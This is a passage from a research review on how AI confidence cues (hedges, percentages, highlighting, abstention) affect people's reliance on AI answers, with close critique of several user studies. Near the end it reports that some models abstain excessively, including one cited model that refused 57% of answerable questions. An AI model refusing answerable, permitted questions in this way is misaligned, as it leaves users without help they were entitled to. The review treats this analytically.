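The study is better evidence that the two phrasings affect people's view of the system differently. On a five-point scale, desire to use the system again averaged 3.25 without hedges, 3.36 with impersonal hedges and 2.91 with first-person ones, which was significantly lower than both other averages. Participants' beliefs about whether the system was competent and well-meaning hardly differed between the groups. One participant complained that the system was "very non-committal in its answers".

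The reasons people gave for the hedges may explain the difference. About 21% of the first-person group blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often thought that the question was hard or that the AI had found conflicting or unreliable information (52% against 41%). "I'm not sure" draws attention to the speaker, while "It's not clear" can describe the evidence.

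Kim and colleagues took both phrasings from marketing research by Oba and Berger, who found that people are more persuaded by a hedged claim in the first person ("I feel like") than by an impersonal one ("It feels like"). This finding seems to conflict with using the first person to warn people. Kim and colleagues suggest that the first person strengthens whatever message it accompanies, so it could make a warning more effective and unjustified confidence more dangerous.

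### Hedges matched to the model's confidence

Hedging words assigned at random show how people react to the words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tied the words to the model's token probabilities to find out how much they could help if they carried real information.

They first measured how much of that information reached users through ordinary answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o gave short answers to trivia questions. For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen option. For trivia, the model judged whether its own answer was true or false, and its confidence was the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not the probability, and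 estimated the chance that the answer was right. In this first experiment, 122 people each rated 40 answers.

Steyvers and colleagues compared a model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in them and found two gaps. The first, the calibration gap, is in how closely confidence matches the model's accuracy. For GPT-3.5, the average error was 0.10 for the model's probabilities and 0.26 for people's estimates, mainly because people overestimated how often the model was right. The second, the discrimination gap, is in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model's probabilities had an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.6 for people who read its explanations.

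In a second experiment, 179 new participants saw explanations that came in three lengths and opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" that the answer was a given option. For all three models, participants gave the lowest confidence estimates after "not sure" and the highest after "sure".

The wording in this experiment did not depend on the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching the wording to the confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to agree. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match if the model's confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" if it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" if it was above 75%. The table shows the resulting AUROCs.

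| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People reading the usual explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| People reading matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Matched wording closed about 65% of the discrimination gap between people and the model for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 51% for GPT-4o mini. For GPT-3.5, people's d′ rose from roughly 0.3 to 0.7, compared with about 1.0 for the model's own probabilities. Calibration also improved, with people's average error for GPT-3.5 falling from 0.26 to 0.15.

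These results are somewhat inflated, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUROC was 0.649, still above the 0.589 for ordinary explanations. The matching is also only a simulation, but the gain does not seem to depend on one way of wording the hedges. In another experiment, 81 people read the usual explanations rewritten to sound either more or less certain, and the same filtering produced AUROCs of 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2.

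The rewriting matters because some of the original hedged explanations differed in content as well as tone. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When it was told to explain briefly why it was not sure, it gave a confused reason and then named a different option as correct. A reader who lost confidence in that answer may have been reacting to the contradiction rather than to the words "not sure".

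Steyvers and colleagues based their hedges on token probabilities. Kumaran found that these predict correctness better than stated confidence does in models that answer without reasoning first, so hedges based on such a model's stated confidence would probably narrow the gap less.

Long explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short one 34, while the version with only the hedge and the answer had about nine. Confidence rose with each increase in length. But across the three models, people's average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the hedge and answer alone, so there was no sign that the extra text helped. A long, fluent explanation may therefore weaken the effect of an accurate hedge on readers.

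### Knowing that an answer is doubtful

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves after seeing the model's. Matched wording improved their estimates of when the model was right, but it did not make their own answers more accurate.

Participants in these experiments had little to replace a doubtful answer with. They chose the model's option 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. On a question with four options, participants who learned that one was probably wrong still had to choose among the other three. On the yes/no questions that Kim and colleagues used, rejecting a wrong answer was enough to get the question right, and participants could also consult other sources. These differences could explain why accuracy rose in one study and not in the other.

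A small 2026 trial also found that hedging did not improve accuracy on a question with four options. Nguyen and Do randomly assigned 151 Vietnamese university students to four conditions and gave them one reading-comprehension question from an advanced English exam. Some students saw an assertive reply that argued for a wrong option. Others saw a reply that argued for the same option with first-person hedges in the style of Kim and colleagues. The students who saw the hedged reply did slightly worse, if anything.

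About 80 students saw one of these two versions and answered a single question on which the AI was always wrong. The trial therefore cannot show whether hedging helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, and it is too small to overturn the earlier result. Nguyen and Do suggest that hesitant wording may have made the AI seem more trustworthy, but they did not test this. A persuasive explanation for the wrong option may instead have outweighed the hedge. The trial is still evidence against the idea that adding "I'm not sure" reliably protects people from a wrong answer.

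### Tone and the search for errors

Many systems now show reasoning along with an answer, and users can inspect that reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether its tone affects how well people find mistakes in it. Each of the 800 participants saw one image with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

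Park and colleagues planted one error in most of the reasoning by leaving out a necessary step, introducing a contradiction, or inventing a detail that was not in the picture or the text. They then varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged version, "likely" and "suggests" in the neutral version, and "definitely" and "clear" in the confident version.

People reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged reasoning, 47.0% with neutral reasoning and 40.5% with confident reasoning. Confident wording reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, a statistically significant difference. The difference between hedged and neutral wording could be due to chance. The study is therefore evidence that confident wording discourages scrutiny, but only weak evidence that hedging encourages it.

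It also doesn't show that people became better at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. Participants reported an error in 39% of cases with a missing step, 69% with a contradiction and 66% with an invented detail, but also in 16% of cases with no planted error. The averages for the three tones make sense only if they include the error-free cases, since the three kinds of flawed reasoning alone would average about 58%. Some of the extra errors people reported with hedged wording may therefore have been false alarms.

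Park and colleagues emphasize that tone left agreement and trust largely unchanged. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.56 with hedged reasoning and 2.70 with confident reasoning. But one should expect an effect of about that size. Among participants who saw flawed reasoning, those who noticed an error rated their trust 1.1 points lower than those who missed it. If noticing causes all of that difference, a ten-percentage-point change in how often people notice errors would shift average trust by only about 0.1, which the study was too small to detect reliably.

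The verdict mattered more than the tone. When the reasoning was sound but the verdict contradicted the benchmark's label, 27% of participants reported an error in the reasoning, compared with 4% when the verdict matched. People seem to have judged the argument partly by whether they liked its conclusion. This is hard to avoid on moral questions, and it limits how far the results apply to factual answers that a user can look up.

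### How people read the words

A hedge can also fail because its readers understand it differently from its author. Park and colleagues treated "likely" as neutral. In the first experiment with Marvin, the invented agent that answered questions about capital cities, Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on "It's most likely" 84% of the time, as often as on "I am sure it's". "Most likely" is stronger than "likely", but these readers took it to express about as much confidence as a claim to be sure.

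Small changes in wording had large effects. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's". The experiment had only 25 people, so one person's choice moves these figures by four points, and the exact order of similar phrases means little. Still, designers can't assume that readers will all respond to "pretty sure" in the same way, since about half accepted the answer and about half chose to look it up.

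Steyvers and colleagues measured more directly how much readers disagreed. They averaged each participant's confidence ratings for each of the nine combinations of wording and length, then correlated these averages between every pair of participants. The average correlation was about 0.55 for the two multiple-choice experiments and 0.34 for the trivia experiment. Readers broadly agreed that "sure" expresses more confidence than "not sure", but they differed considerably in how much weight they gave wording and length. Even if a model always used "somewhat sure" for answers with a 70% chance of being right, its users would not reliably read the phrase as 70%.

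Readers can also miss an indirect warning. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how speakers of English, German and Chinese understood models' replies to false statements. Some replies rejected the statement explicitly, some challenged it indirectly, and others affirmed it before raising a problem. Most of these forms of pushback did not reliably convey to readers that the statement was inaccurate.

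## Do percentages, labels and highlighted text work better than words?

Readers disagree about how sure "somewhat sure" is, and a percentage should remove that ambiguity. Highlighting can mark only the doubtful part of an answer. In most experiments, people noticed these displays and reacted to them, but only occasionally made better decisions.

### Following the AI when it is confident

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For each record, participants saw eight attributes, such as age and occupation, and how often people with each attribute earned more than $50,000. They made a prediction and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Some also saw a well-calibrated confidence score, worded as how many times out of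 ten the AI was right about similar people.

After 20 practice cases with feedback, each participant judged 40 more, spread evenly over AI confidence levels from 50% to 100%. People who saw the AI's confidence scores followed it more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see them followed it about equally often at every level. The pattern was the same when participants decided whether to hand a case over to the AI without seeing its prediction.

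So people matched their reliance to the AI's confidence, as the designers had hoped. But their final predictions did not become significantly more accurate.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, participants alone were right about 65% of the time and the AI 75%. The AI's lead shrank when its confidence was low, but it never disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because people and the AI tended to fail on the same cases.

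When a person and an AI disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. So if the AI is more accurate than people in some group of cases, it is right in more than half of the disagreements in that group. In this experiment, the AI was more accurate than people even in the cases where it was least confident, so a low score alone was no reason for participants to prefer their own answer. When the AI was highly confident, participants seldom disagreed with it, so being more willing to switch to its answer changed few decisions. The scores helped identify the cases where the AI was likely to be wrong, but participants needed to know where they were more likely to be right than the AI.

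Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the AI by training a second version without marital status, the most useful attribute, and telling these participants that they had information the AI lacked. This made no significant difference. The advantage was small, since the second version was still 83% accurate on test data, compared with 84% for the full version. With only nine people in each of the eight conditions, the experiment could also have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

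Medical specialists can draw more on their own knowledge. In Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 28 radiologists, oncologists and other clinicians judged whether breast ultrasound images showed healthy tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant one. They worked first alone, then with an AI's suggestions, and then with suggestions plus a percentage for each diagnosis. In later stages, the AI also marked the suspected tumour. The AI was right about 81% of the time.

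When the AI's top percentage was below 90%, clinicians trusted its suggestion less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide than when they saw no percentages. On five-point scales, trust was 0.16 points lower and agreement was 0.19 points lower. When the AI's confidence was high, trust was only 0.10 points higher, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.169), although the paper's abstract states that high confidence "substantially increased trust".

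The effect on accuracy is harder to interpret. Rezaeian and colleagues report that accuracy fell by a significant 1.5 percentage points when the AI's confidence was high, which they attribute to overreliance, and by a non-significant 8.7 points when it was low. These two figures appear to have been swapped. The estimates for high and low confidence are about equally precise for every other outcome in the same analysis, but here the high-confidence estimate would have to be about 30 times more precise. If the figures were swapped, the significant fall at high confidence was 8.7 points.

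Even that would not show that the percentages did harm. Every clinician went through the stages in the same order, and the comparison is between high-confidence cases from later stages and all cases from an earlier one, so harder images or fatigue could also explain a fall. Rezaeian and colleagues do not report agreement with right and wrong suggestions separately, so we can't tell whether low scores helped clinicians distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones or only made them more cautious.

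### What people read into a confidence level

The largest experiment on these displays, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), compared several types directly. Each of 5,151 adults in the United States saw one screenshot of a question to a chatbot and its answer, which was either right or wrong. The question was about the dose of a blood-pressure drug, caring for a snake plant or calculating an acceleration.

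Some participants saw a label under the answer that gave the chatbot's confidence as high or low. Others saw the same information in a more prominent bubble, as a percentage (85% or 30%), or in a sentence with source icons. One group saw only the source icons, and another saw no indicator. The confidence shown was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers with high confidence at 3.77 on average and those with low confidence at 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, respectively. The confidence level was meaningless, but it affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and neither had much effect. One wrong answer gave a drug's starting dose as 500 mg instead of 100 mg, and another advised watering a snake plant every day.

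The four ways of showing confidence (percentages, labels, bubbles and sentences) did not differ significantly in their effect on perceived accuracy. The small size of the effect is surprising, because a reader who took 85% and 30% literally should have judged the two answers very differently. But each participant saw only one of these scores and had no other to compare it with.

Labels led to slightly more initial trust than percentages, but the indicators no longer differed significantly in trust once participants learned whether the answer was right. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong.

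When answers turned out to be wrong, trust fell further on average after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones (0.57 against 0.41 points). Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors are especially damaging and that developers should prefer cautious indicators. Part of the difference may have arisen because high confidence had made people's first impressions more favourable, so their trust had further to fall. The experiment also measured only opinions, and participants neither had to act on an answer nor had a chance to check it.

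*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a related pattern in a study where participants did make decisions. Their confidence in those decisions, on a seven-point scale, was about 0.25 points higher when the AI was more certain, but only about 0.14 points higher when its advice was correct.

Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight regular AI users aged 16 to 29. The users disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

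Most of the eight participants preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, though some said a percentage was vague unless they knew how the system had calculated it. One participant assumed that a confident chatbot had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Another planned to use the score to decide how much research to do, which is closer to what designers intend.

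Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 people who used AI at least monthly. For health or medical advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked answers. They were more likely to look for information online or read the sources.

### Which words should a system highlight?

A single percentage doesn't show the user where an error might be. Highlighting could narrow down where to look. Token probabilities seem a convenient way to choose which words to highlight, but a word can be improbable without being wrong.

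*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed with computer code that a low probability does not always mean a mistake. When a model names a new variable, many names would work, so each has a low probability. If the name is highlighted for that reason, a programmer may look for a mistake that is not there. The paper proposed instead highlighting the tokens that a programmer would probably need to change.

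The researchers found those tokens by asking earlier participants to repair code written by Codex, an OpenAI model. Six people worked on each piece of code, and the researchers highlighted whatever at least four of them had edited. One program, for example, added an unwanted "0" to the end of every result. Highlighting by likely edits marked only that "0", while highlighting by token probability marked correct words such as "if" and "return". Across the three programs in the study, the two methods highlighted about the same amount of text.

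Thirty programmers at a large technology company then had ten minutes to repair each of the three programs. They saw one program with each kind of highlighting and one with none.

| | No highlighting | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Average share of tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Programmers were significantly faster when likely edits were highlighted than when improbable tokens were. They were also faster than with no highlighting, but that difference fell just short of significance. The share of tests passed did not differ significantly between the three conditions, although the averages were up to 20 percentage points apart.

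The programmers also seem to have distinguished useful highlights from unhelpful ones. They left 35% of the tokens likely to be edited unchanged when these were highlighted, compared with 54% when they were not. Highlighting improbable tokens made almost no difference (they left 74% unchanged with highlights and 77% without), and some participants called those highlights noise.

This is close to a best case for highlighting. The researchers knew which tokens to mark because other people had already repaired the same code. A real product would have to predict the edits to new code, perhaps from records of what programmers changed in similar situations.

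Highlighting based on token probabilities worked little better in ordinary prose. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two difficult reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be right or wrong, and answered again. For one group, the researchers highlighted words with a probability below about 61% in pink, or in red if the probability was below about 37%.

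Among people whose first answer differed from the advice, highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 56% to 38%. Acceptance of right advice also fell, from 66% to 52%, though that drop was not statistically significant. Based on these figures, d′, a measure of how well people told right advice from wrong, was about 0.26 without highlighting and 0.36 with it. If highlighting had only made people less willing to accept any advice, they would have accepted about 48% of the right advice. They accepted 52%, so better discrimination accounts for only about four percentage points.

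A plain disclaimer at the end of every reply, reminding people to verify the information, did better on these questions. People who saw it accepted 71% of right advice and 44% of wrong advice, for a d′ of about 0.70. Because the disclaimer appeared on every reply, it could not help anyone identify the wrong advice, but like the randomly placed hedges that Kim and colleagues tested, it may have prompted people to think harder. The result did not recur when the same participants estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, and Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a disclaimer that never changes.

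People who saw highlighted text also spent longer on the advice and rated it as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw plain text. On the law-school questions, their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the AI than after right ones.

The clearest success comes from an experiment that highlighted numbers. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length. Participants could query a search tool built on GPT-3. One group saw its answers in plain text. A second saw measurements highlighted in red if the model had assigned them a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third saw only the red highlights.

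On the last of three pairs of cars, the tool's first answer was often wrong. Only 26% of people without highlighting chose the right car, fewer than the 50% expected from guessing. The figure was 53% with red highlights and 58% with both colours. The groups performed about equally well on the two earlier pairs, where the tool was mostly right.

The highlights worked by prompting people to ask more follow-up questions, mostly when the answer was wrong. Among participants whose first question covered the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up on the last pair, where the answer was wrong, compared with two of 19 without it. On the previous pair, where the answer was right, five of 24 with highlighting did so, compared with two of 19 without it.

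A warning is most useful when it marks an actual error and the user can quickly correct it. Spatharioti and colleagues designed their task to allow this. They gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question about the last pair, so its errors usually came with low confidence and a second question usually brought the right answer. Token probabilities may also indicate uncertainty better for numbers than for prose, because there are fewer ways to word a measurement. But participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment could not ask follow-up questions and were told not to consult other sources.

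### One score, a score for each step or a shade for each word

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether more detailed displays of uncertainty make people more careful. The study's design was based on that of Kim and colleagues. Its 192 participants had all used chatbots before, and none worked in medicine. They answered eight yes/no medical questions with the help of GPT-4o mini, which was right on four of them. They could open links in the answers or search the web.

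One group of 48 saw no uncertainty information. A second group saw a bar with one score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score. A fourth saw words shaded in red according to their token probabilities, and could adjust the amount of shading. The scores in the bar and the diagram came from confidence estimates in the model's text output.

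Word-level shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, a significant increase. The other two displays barely changed it. The table separates right answers from wrong ones. Its acceptance rates come from the paper's text and differ by a few points from those in one of the paper's tables. The last three columns are calculated from these rates.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Accuracy if half of the AI's answers are right | Accuracy if nine in ten are right |
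|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | 66% | 79% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | 61% | 73% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | 65% | 79% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | 66% | 84% |

People who saw the shading accepted more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. They may have been slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but in the paper's other set of figures they were slightly worse, with a d′ (a measure of that ability) of 0.97, compared with 0.99 for no display. Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant evidence that any display changed how strongly acceptance depended on whether the AI was right.

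Participants' accuracy did not improve either. It was 65.7% without a display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one, and none of the differences was significant. The last column suggests that word-level shading could still help people who use a more accurate AI, by making them more willing to accept its answers.

Step-level scores, by contrast, made people less likely to click a link (31.8% of questions against 55.7%) or search the web (24.7% against 34.2%), and more likely to say they had based their answer on the AI (74.3% against 67.5%). Villavicencio and colleagues think that participants treated the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere, much like the interviewee who took confidence to mean that the chatbot had done the checking.

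The exact drop in link-clicking is doubtful. Elsewhere, the paper gives the step-level group's rates as 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which cannot average 31.8%. One of its tables also has a margin of error for link-clicking that extends above 100%. The figures for web searches are more consistent. People with step-level scores searched less than people who saw no scores, and they searched more often when the AI was wrong (33.9% of questions) than when it was right (15.7%). People who saw no scores showed no significant difference of this kind. However, the two groups accepted equally many wrong answers.

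Checking may have been too hard. One participant described checking answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got half of the questions wrong. People with step-level scores at least rated their confidence in their own answers lower, at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for people without a display.

The experiment cannot show which level of detail is best, because the displays also differed in appearance and in where their numbers came from. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to reproduce what current systems offer, including overconfidence on wrong answers, so they did not choose answers whose scores predicted correctness well. People might have made better decisions with better scores. The study also compared three displays on at least ten outcomes, so one or two of the significant differences could be due to chance.

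A more detailed display may lower people's trust in an AI without changing how much they rely on its answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks answers about research papers into separate claims and shows the evidence for each. Participants trusted the language model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance did not change significantly. One explanation in the paper is that people became warier of the model but trusted the interface because its openness reassured them.

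Highlighting only part of an answer may also lead readers to assume that someone has checked the rest. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of each passage in an answer, warns of this risk. The method draws on how consistently a model repeats a claim, so mistakes the model makes every time get the lowest uncertainty scores and would be left unhighlighted.

The programmers who repaired the code with the unwanted "0" faced a small version of this problem. Deleting the "0" was enough to pass the tests they could run, but the program still mishandled one unusual input. Three of the nine people who saw the "0" highlighted missed this second error, as did three of the ten who saw improbable tokens highlighted and two of the eleven who saw no highlighting. Highlighting the "0" therefore did not clearly make people miss the error more often. But among those who missed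 it, people who saw the "0" highlighted submitted their code sooner, after an average of 6.8 minutes, compared with 7.5 minutes without highlighting and about nine with improbable tokens highlighted.

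## What do people do when a system declines to answer?

A system that hedges still gives its doubtful answer and leaves the user to judge it. If it abstains instead, the withheld answer can't mislead the user, who must look elsewhere, guess or do without. Hedging and abstention overlap in practice. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether language models decline questions they cannot properly answer, counts "I am not sure" as an abstention, along with replies that point out a problem in the question.

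### Coverage and selective accuracy

If a system sometimes declines to answer, its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. It can usually raise its selective accuracy by answering fewer questions.

Suppose a system faces 100 yes/no questions. Its answer has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, 75% on another 40, and 40% on the last 20. The table's last two columns show how many questions a user gets right if they accept every answer the system gives and, when it declines, either guess or ask a colleague who is right 80% of the time.

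| The system answers | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Right answers withheld | User's score, guessing the rest | User's score, asking the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 76% | 0 | 76 | 76 |
| All but the 20 most doubtful | 80% | 85% | 8 | 78 | 84 |
| Only the 40 surest | 40% | 95% | 38 | 68 | 86 |

The best number of questions for the system to answer depends on what the user can do without it. A user who can only guess does best when the system answers 80 questions, compared with 40 for a user who can ask a good colleague.

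Abstention also discards information. If the system instead showed its 20 most doubtful answers with an accurate "40% sure" label, a user could reverse them and get 80 questions right, compared with 78 under abstention. A user who ignored the labels and accepted every answer would get 76. So abstention helps people who don't respond to warnings, but leads to worse results for those who would have used them well.

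Abstaining helps only if the system declines the questions it is likely to get wrong. A system that abstains at random answers fewer questions without becoming more accurate on the rest. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding an "Unknown" option to true/false questions made every tested model abstain far more often. Without that option, the models got most of the same questions right, though guessing would get half of them right. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, made the fewest errors when it answered but refused 57% of the answerable questions.

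### Telling people that the AI has deferred

Motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti take far more pictures than conservationists can inspect, and about seven in ten contain no animal. Bondi, Koster and colleagues built a system that sorted about 99% of the images itself, with 97.8% accuracy, and deferred the rest to people (*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, 2021). They estimated that it would cut human review from 302 hours a month to about three. On the deferred images, the system's own predictions were right only 57.7% of the time.

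They then asked 198 people to look for animals in 80 images on which the AI had deferred, chosen so that its prediction was right on half. Each image came with a notice of the deferral, the AI's prediction, both or neither. People were right 61.9% of the time with only the notice and 58.4% with neither. The published averages imply about 59% with both and 56% with only the prediction.

Compared with showing no message, showing the prediction alone raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Bondi and colleagues say the imbalance arose because people and the model struggled with the same images, so when the model was right, people mostly agreed with it already. At these rates, showing a prediction improves accuracy overall only if the prediction is right more than 63% of the time. The model was right on 57.7% of deferred images,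 so showing its predictions on them would slightly lower accuracy.

The benefit of the notice is harder to explain. Like the random hedges that Kim and colleagues tested, the notice contained no information about which images were harder, because the AI had deferred on all 80. Bondi and colleagues think the notice made people concentrate, but they did not record how long people took.

Wrong suggestions did even more damage in *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023), which asked 108 people to decide whether phrases from shoppers' descriptions referred to a laptop or a jacket. About a third of the phrases were ambiguous. On these, people were right 76% of the time with correct suggestions, 69% when the system abstained and 42% with wrong suggestions. By these figures, showing suggestions on ambiguous phrases is better than abstaining only if at least about four in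 five are correct. Yet around half of the people who saw suggestions said the suggestions had not influenced them.

Abstention worked less well when the AI withheld only part of its advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause it alone or together, so the clinicians made three treatment decisions for each patient. After three cases without AI, one group saw the AI's estimates for all three conditions. The other group saw the same, except that the message "the model defers to you" replaced estimates that were likely to mislead. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which estimates to withhold, and about 89% of those withheld were wrong, a rate that a real system would be unlikely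 to match.

The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's estimate was in this mostly wrong set.

| | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Estimates shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Estimates withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the estimates prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the estimates. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians read the deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though all of them had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this.

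That explanation accounts for only part of the result. If clinicians had only become more reluctant to treat, they should also have given fewer unneeded treatments, about 29% instead of 41%. They seem to have become worse at telling which patients needed treatment. This is tentative because the margins of error are wide, the cases without AI always came first, and the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by two points among those who had.

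Developers often estimate the benefit of abstention by assuming that people will decide the cases the system declines as well as they would without AI. People did better than that in the Serengeti experiment and probably worse in the clinical one.

### When users stop saying "I don't know"

Users can abstain too, but they rarely do once an AI has offered them an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave the answer blank or say they didn't know. Some could consult a language model that got almost all of the questions wrong.

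In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it. When no money was at stake, people without AI declined to answer 35% of the questions, compared with 1% for people who saw the AI's answer.

The AI's wrong answers must have displaced some right ones, because people without money at stake answered 27.5% of the questions correctly on their own and 9.2% with AI. Average confidence, measured in one experiment on a scale from 0 to 100, was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. The statement in the paper's abstract that confidence "nearly doubled" describes only the participants who were playing for money (37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it).

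Those participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The incentive made people with AI somewhat more accurate (14–17% right, up from 7–11%), and they consulted the AI less when they had the choice. But they still declined only 2–8% of the questions.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The confidence ratings allow a simpler explanation. Gains and losses were equal, so answering was the better choice whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. People with AI put their chance at 73.5% on average, so it made sense for them to answer. Their mistake was to believe the AI, and they had no warning that it was unreliable on this subject.

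The experiments cannot show how well people tell good advice from bad, because the advice was nearly always wrong. No group saw an AI that sometimes said "I don't know" itself. But the results show why it matters whether a system abstains, since its users probably won't abstain if it doesn't.

### Would users leave?

The commercial objection to abstention is that people will stop using a system that often declines to answer. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield makes this case in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, an essay republished by Live Science that responds to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to stop rewarding models for guessing. According to *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, a news report on the essay, Xing predicts that users could quickly get frustrated and leave if ChatGPT admitted ignorance just 30% of the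 time.

People dislike refusals. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people 18 general-knowledge questions with AI answers, half right and half wrong. For most participants, the AI declined to answer either two or four of the questions. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was about 3.8 for right answers and 3.0 for wrong ones (calculated from the published averages), but only 1.2 for an unexplained refusal. Participants preferred wrong answers to refusals even though they rated wrong answers less accurate than right ones.

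Giving a reason for declining, such as "I found conflicting information", raised satisfaction with the refusal to 1.9 when the AI declined two questions. When it declined four, satisfaction with a reason was 1.4, not significantly higher than without one.

However, the refusals did not significantly change people's overall rating of the system, which covered its competence, trustworthiness and usefulness and whether they intended to use it in future. Only people with a strong need for definite answers rated the refusing systems lower, by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Participants had little reason to value a refusal, because they did not have to act on any answer and so a wrong one had no consequences for them.

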